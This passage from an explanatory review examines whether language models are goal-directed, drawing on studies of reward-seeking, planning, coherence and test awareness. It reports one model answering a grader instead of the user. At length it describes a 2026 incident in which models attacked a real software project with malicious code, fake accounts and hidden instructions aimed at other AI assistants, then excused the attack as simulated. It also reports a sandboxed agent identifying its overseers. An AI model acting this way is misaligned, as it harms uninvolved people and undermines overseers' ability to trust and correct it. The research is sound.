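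Reading the model's reasoning is a less reliable way to detect reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' summary of the work, gives a clear example in which a user asked for a random odd number and the model answered 4, after reasoning about a stray piece of data in the request that mentioned a grader rewarding even numbers. But both versions of o3 that the researchers examined mentioned graders in about 30% of their transcripts on tests for this kind of behaviour, so how often they did so would not have revealed how much more the later version's honesty depended on the grader.

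This is strong evidence that one training run made a model more of a reward-seeker, at least on coding tasks, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning always does so. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, but it is a reason not to generalize from the o3 result.

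### Why some habits spread

A simple equation helps to explain when training makes a habit more common. Suppose a model can approach a task in several ways. Let w_i be the chance that it uses approach *i*, r_i the average reward this approach earns, and R̄ the average reward over all approaches. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that basic reinforcement learning changes the approach's underlying score, η_i, at the rate:

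dη_i/dt = w_i (r_i − R̄)

A higher score makes the model use the approach more often. Suppose a model thinks about the grader in 1% of its attempts and succeeds in 80% of those, compared with 60% of the others. Its average success rate is 60.2%, which is 0.198 below the rate when it thinks about the grader, so the score for thinking about the grader rises at a rate of 0.01 × 0.198, or about 0.002. If it thought about the grader in half its attempts, with the same two success rates, the average would be 70% and the score would rise at 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, about 25 times as fast.

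An approach that is already common therefore has a large advantage. Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's dispositions before reinforcement learning affect the result, calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic. An approach the model never tries has a w_i of zero and can't become more common, no matter how well it would score. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* concludes that developers should pay attention to both what they reward and which motivations a model tries out during training.

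Approaches also improve with practice. If the model gets better at the task without thinking about the grader, the habit of thinking about the grader may lose its advantage in success rate before it has spread. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical model to argue that this is less likely when training is varied. A trick for one programming task may be useless on the next, but asking what the grader wants can help with both, so practicing the habit on each task strengthens it for the others. In the mathematical model, the rarer the habit is at the start, the more varied training must be for it to take over. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency multiplies the required variety by about the same factor.

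Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and kinds of training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

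This would make reward-seeking a likely result of the broad training that developers now give language models. But careful reasoning and honest effort also work across many environments, so training on varied environments isn't enough to favour reward-seeking over them. Reward-seeking also has to earn more reward than they do, which is most likely when a grader has flaws that a model can exploit. If the grader always rewarded exactly what the developers wanted, seeking reward and trying to do the task well could earn the same reward.

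Motives other than reward-seeking are also consistent with high reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motives are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. A model of training that predicts that rewarded behaviour will spread does not distinguish between motives that lead to the same behaviour.

### Comparing training models with definitions of agency

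In the coin experiment, an observer using Dennett's intentional stance would probably have expected the agent to go for the coin. Hubinger and colleagues' definition and Ngo's six abilities describe how a system pursues a goal, so an observer could not have used either to predict which goal this agent had.

A model like Brown and Young's would have treated the coin and the end of the level as two features that always occurred together, and would have predicted some attraction to both. To predict which attraction was stronger, the observer would have needed results from similar agents showing which features this kind of network learns most easily. This would have taken more work, but the observer could have made a correct prediction before anyone moved the coin, which is what Ngo wanted from a theory of goals.

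For language models, the advantage is much smaller so far. Nobody has a list of the features their goals might depend on, like the one Brown and Young had for objects in a maze. The effects of training also vary between models. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) rewarded the open model GPT-OSS-20B for traits such as truthfulness and found that it improved on other kinds of task too. The same method had much weaker effects on other models, perhaps because the training data weren't good enough for them or because they had less room to improve.

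Models of training are therefore the better tool for predicting a system's goals, but for advanced systems they can currently predict at most which habits are likely to become more common. They also can't replace an account of goals, because researchers have to decide what counts as a goal before they can measure how training changes it. For example, Højmark and colleagues could track reward-seeking through o3's training because they had defined it by how the model's behaviour would change if it held different beliefs about the grader.

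## Which of the abilities current language models show

Researchers have tested language models for abilities similar to most of Ngo's six, though few had his list in mind. Newer models have since replaced many of those tested, so a poor result from 2025 may not hold for a model released in late 2026.

### Planning in a grid world

The maze experiment that Arghal and colleagues ran on GPT-OSS-20B is also one of the more detailed tests of planning. They gave the model a square grid as text, with one symbol per square, and asked it to reach a goal square by choosing one move at a time. The grids measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and ranged from open floors to mazes without loops. The model was always shown the whole grid, so it didn't have to explore or remember where it had been. When the researchers instead hid part of the grid, language models, including leading ones, did badly and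 often revisited the same squares.

A move counted as correct if it was on a shortest route to the goal. On open grids, where the model only had to head towards the goal, all of its moves were correct. In mazes without loops, where planning matters most, the model got 67% right. Only one of the four directions is correct at any point in such a maze, so 67% is well above chance but far from reliable. Reflecting or rotating the grids made no significant difference, which suggests the model wasn't relying on a fixed habit such as trying the right-hand side first.

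The researchers also tried grids with keys.

| Grid | Runs in which the model took the key | Runs in which it reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| A key that opens a door on the way to the goal | 100% | 100% |
| A key but no door | 17% | 99% |
| Two equally short routes, with a useless key on one | 67% | 71% |
| The same two routes without a key | | 76% |

The model could fetch something it needed before heading for the goal, but it also sometimes moved towards keys it didn't need. In the grids without a door, under 3% of its moves were wrong, and 75% of those took it towards the key, compared with about half for random steps. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that its instructions didn't always override this association.

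A rough map of the grid recovered from the model's internal activity identified about 70% of squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their real positions, but it was poor at identifying walls. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if this map had been accurate. Some of its mistakes may therefore come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than bad planning. This evidence is weak because a wrong move will often fit an inaccurate map by chance. The model's moves also matched the real grid slightly better than the map.

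To look for plans, the researchers trained another network to predict the model's next ten moves at once from its internal activity. Just before the model began its written reasoning, the network got the first five moves right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time, but that is easy to beat because routes often continue in a straight line. After the reasoning, the network was better at predicting the first move (66%, up from 42%) and worse at predicting five or more. The model may first represent the whole route and then mainly the next step.

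When researchers changed the internal plan in the Sokoban networks, the moves changed to match. Arghal and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-OSS-20B by altering its internal record of where it or the goal was. This affected its moves only when they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. They have therefore found information about upcoming moves inside the model, but have not yet shown that it contains a plan that controls those moves.

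### Whether models use the skills they have

A model can fail at a task because it lacks a skill or because it doesn't fully use one. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness doesn't separate these. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to do so by defining goal-directedness as:

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of skills − random result)

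A score of 1 means the model did as well as its skills allow, even if it did the task badly. A score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement is typically wrong by about a tenth of the block's height. Averaging sixteen measurements of an 8-centimetre block reduces the typical error from about 0.8 centimetres to about 0.2.

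The researchers estimate how well the model would do if it fully used its skills. They first ask it only to find the height of a single block, and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. Suppose two random blocks out of five make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5. If the simulated builder averages 17 and the model averages 16.5, the model's score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

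In the other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height. One task only required it to name the best division. Another also required it to build the towers, and the last required it to measure the blocks first as well. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of a full score on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, and came so close that the researchers couldn't be sure they fell short.

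Every model took fewer measurements when finding the blocks' heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once before continuing. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only a little.

Models that scored well on one task tended to score well on the others, so the measure seems to capture a fairly general trait. But it depends on the assumption that a model uses its skills more fully on a short task than on a long one. It also covers only the goal in the instructions. A model trained to keep its answers short may stop measuring because it is pursuing brevity instead. The study left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the results of their own actions. Such models are now standard, so the scores are probably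 out of date.

### Flexibility

One of the tower-building tasks also tested how models cope with disruption. One action in five had a random result, and one status update in five included an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still did about as well as expected from their separate skills.

In another test, the tower fell once it reached a certain height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Except for the Gemini models, models that scored higher on the main tasks were more likely to rebuild. This measures persistence more than flexibility, because a model could rebuild the tower by repeating what it had done before. A better test of flexibility would make the old plan unworkable, for example by removing one of the blocks that plan used.

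### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Unity, in Ngo's account, means that all of a system works towards the plan it judges best. The best-known study that seems to bear on this is by Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, which came out of a research programme at Anthropic. They asked whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. For a numerical answer, the average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

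error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. The researchers define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error, which is squared bias plus variance. If the right answer is 10, a model that answers 12, 13, 13 and 14 has an average of 13, a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 0.5, so its error-incoherence is 0.5/9.5, or about 5%. A model that answers 7, 9, 11 and 13 is right on average, so all of its error is variance and its error-incoherence is 100%.

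The researchers used similar measures for multiple-choice questions and for software repairs, where they recorded which tests a model's code passed. They gave each question or task to a model at least 30 times. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, an open model.

The models' errors were less consistent on questions they reasoned about for longer. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts had higher error-incoherence, although they were about as accurate as shorter ones. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though that trend was noisy.

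Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems' failures at complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for goals that developers reward by mistake, which could still lead to consistent errors.

RobertM, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, disputes this in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. A model with a bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 would have an error-incoherence of almost 100%, but it would hardly ever make a serious error and could be extremely good at pursuing a goal. Bias can also come from a lack of ability, as when a model always makes the same mistake in long division without having the wrong answer as its goal.

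In replies under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the researchers agreed that some of their writing had overstated what the results mean for superintelligent systems. One of them suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had studied. But they defended the measure, arguing that if a powerful model's errors are mostly variance, any unintended goal it pursues will probably differ between copies, which seems safer than many copies pursuing the same one.

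*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison between long and short attempts. Perhaps only one or two answers to a question have a short argument in their favour, while a long argument can make any answer look plausible. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the question, whichever model answered it.

Even if the results are right, they don't measure unity, because they compare separate attempts. A man who tosses a coin every Saturday to choose between the beach and the mountains, and then spends the whole day there, is unified each Saturday even though his choices are inconsistent from week to week. Similarly, a language model could pursue a different plan each time it starts a task and still direct everything it does in that attempt toward the plan. To measure unity, researchers would have to look for parts of a single attempt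 that work against each other.

### Preference coherence

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) studied preference coherence by asking language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes described in text. A single utility function fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. If preferences become more consistent as models get larger, this supports Grace's idea of a pressure towards consistency.

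However, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the preferences models express can change with how a question is presented. Forcing a model to choose also makes it hard to distinguish indifference from the preferential gaps that Thornley described. Even perfectly consistent answers need not match what the model does when working on a task.

### The attack on a real software project

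In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, discovered that AI models had acted against real people during its tests. In a follow-up investigation published in October, it found that what one of the models did differed greatly from what it said when asked. AISI had asked this model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network in a hacking exercise. The model had access to the real internet, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

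In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project, made several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack. On a long task, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model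 continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it kept attacking, and did so in every run even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

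The same gap appeared in other models. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file is no evidence either way. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model looks for grounds to consider its approach acceptable instead of weighing the evidence.

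This may mean that Mythos 5 lacks unity, because its judgement about harm doesn't influence the part of it that chooses actions. Similarly, a driver may sincerely think texting at the wheel is dangerous and do it anyway. Or Mythos 5 may be highly unified around completing the exercise, with its answers about harm playing no part in what it pursues. Researchers could learn more by giving it two equally effective ways to finish, only one of which harms someone. If it reliably avoided the harmful one, its judgement about harm would have some influence on its actions.

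Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good behaviour may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they couldn't test this without detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. Whatever the cause, a forecaster who relied on the model's answers would have been wrong about its behaviour.

Among newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 didn't attack in these experiments. But UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made such attacks in simulated exercises more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

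### Self-awareness and knowing about tests

Most evidence about self-awareness concerns whether models can tell when someone is testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models a thousand prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. For a random example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. This is a limited measure of self-awareness, because a model can sort transcripts by style without representing itself.

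The evidence is better when a model recognises its own situation and acts differently as a result. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models that mentioned they might be in an alignment test generally didn't attack. They think this may partly explain why Opus 5.5 did better than earlier Claude models. They left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays of the incident because it recognised too often that it was in a simulation.

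UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes another kind of test, in which the institute ran an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research. Doing this takes skill at reasoning from clues as much as self-awareness, but a system would need facts like these to work out who could switch it off.

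Ngo's definition requires a system to understand that its behaviour affects the world, which is different from knowing that it is in a test. Mythos 5 was right that it was in a test, but it mistakenly assumed that the real people it had found on the internet were part of the test. It therefore failed to act on the fact that its actions had real effects.

A model that can recognise tests is also harder to evaluate, because it may behave well only during them. Bad behaviour is hard to interpret too, because a model that attacks a person it correctly believes to be simulated might not attack a real one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking such attacks seriously anyway, partly because Mythos 5 also excused an attack on a real target by saying the target was simulated.

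### Consequentialism

Some experiments on language models come close to the test in which researchers make a rat's food less valuable and see whether the rat still presses the lever, but nobody seems to have designed a full equivalent.

In Arghal and colleagues' grids, GPT-OSS-20B always took a key when it opened a door, but took it only 17% of the time when there was no door. The model therefore pursued the key mostly because it could open a door, though taking it when there was no door resembles a habit. In Højmark and colleagues' study of reward-seeking, o3 changed its behaviour when its beliefs about what its grader rewarded changed. This also looks like sensitivity to outcomes, although a model that simply followed the rule "do what the grader prefers" would behave the same way.

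The altered summaries in the Mythos 5 investigation changed what the model had reason to expect from an attack. Evidence that an attack would hurt a real person made no difference, while an explicit instruction not to attack stopped most of the attacks. This doesn't show that the model ignored outcomes in general, because its choices may have depended only on whether the attack would help it complete the exercise. Adding evidence that the maintainer's project was useless for that purpose would test this. If the model still attacked, its behavior would look more like a habit, of the kind seen in rats, than a means to an end.

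Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. This suggests that the models carried out many attacks without much thought about their wider effects, although a model might consider harm without writing about it.

### Scale and the length of tasks

Scale is the ability with the least direct evidence. AI systems can complete longer and longer tasks. For instance, UK AISI reports that the length of the hacking tasks leading models can complete without help has been doubling every few months. This doesn't necessarily show that the models take a longer view, because researchers usually measure a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, and a model may finish a day's work in much less than a day.

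Even a task that takes a long time may not require concern for distant effects. A night watchman can guard the same building for forty years without thinking beyond the next morning. Similarly, a model can repair a large program by fixing hundreds of errors as they come up. If it does plan ahead, it may plan only to the end of the task, since its training usually didn't reward planning beyond that.

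Everitt and colleagues' results suggest that some models from early 2025 gave too little weight to effects a few steps away. The models took too few measurements at the start of a task, when measuring would help only later, but the best ones built the final towers as well as they did when building was the whole task. The researchers wonder whether models give later effects more weight near the end of a task, but this is only a guess.

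A direct test would keep a task the same and change only its distant effects. For example, researchers could offer a model two equally quick ways to repair a program and mention, among many other details, that one of them will fail in ten years. They could then swap which repair will fail and see whether the model's choice changes. This would measure scale in Ngo's sense, which requires only that distant outcomes sometimes affect what a system does now. It wouldn't show that the model has a large-scale goal of its own, because most people who ask for a repair want it to last, and the model might only be doing what they want. To tell the difference, the researchers would also need cases where nobody who instructed the model cares about the distant effect.
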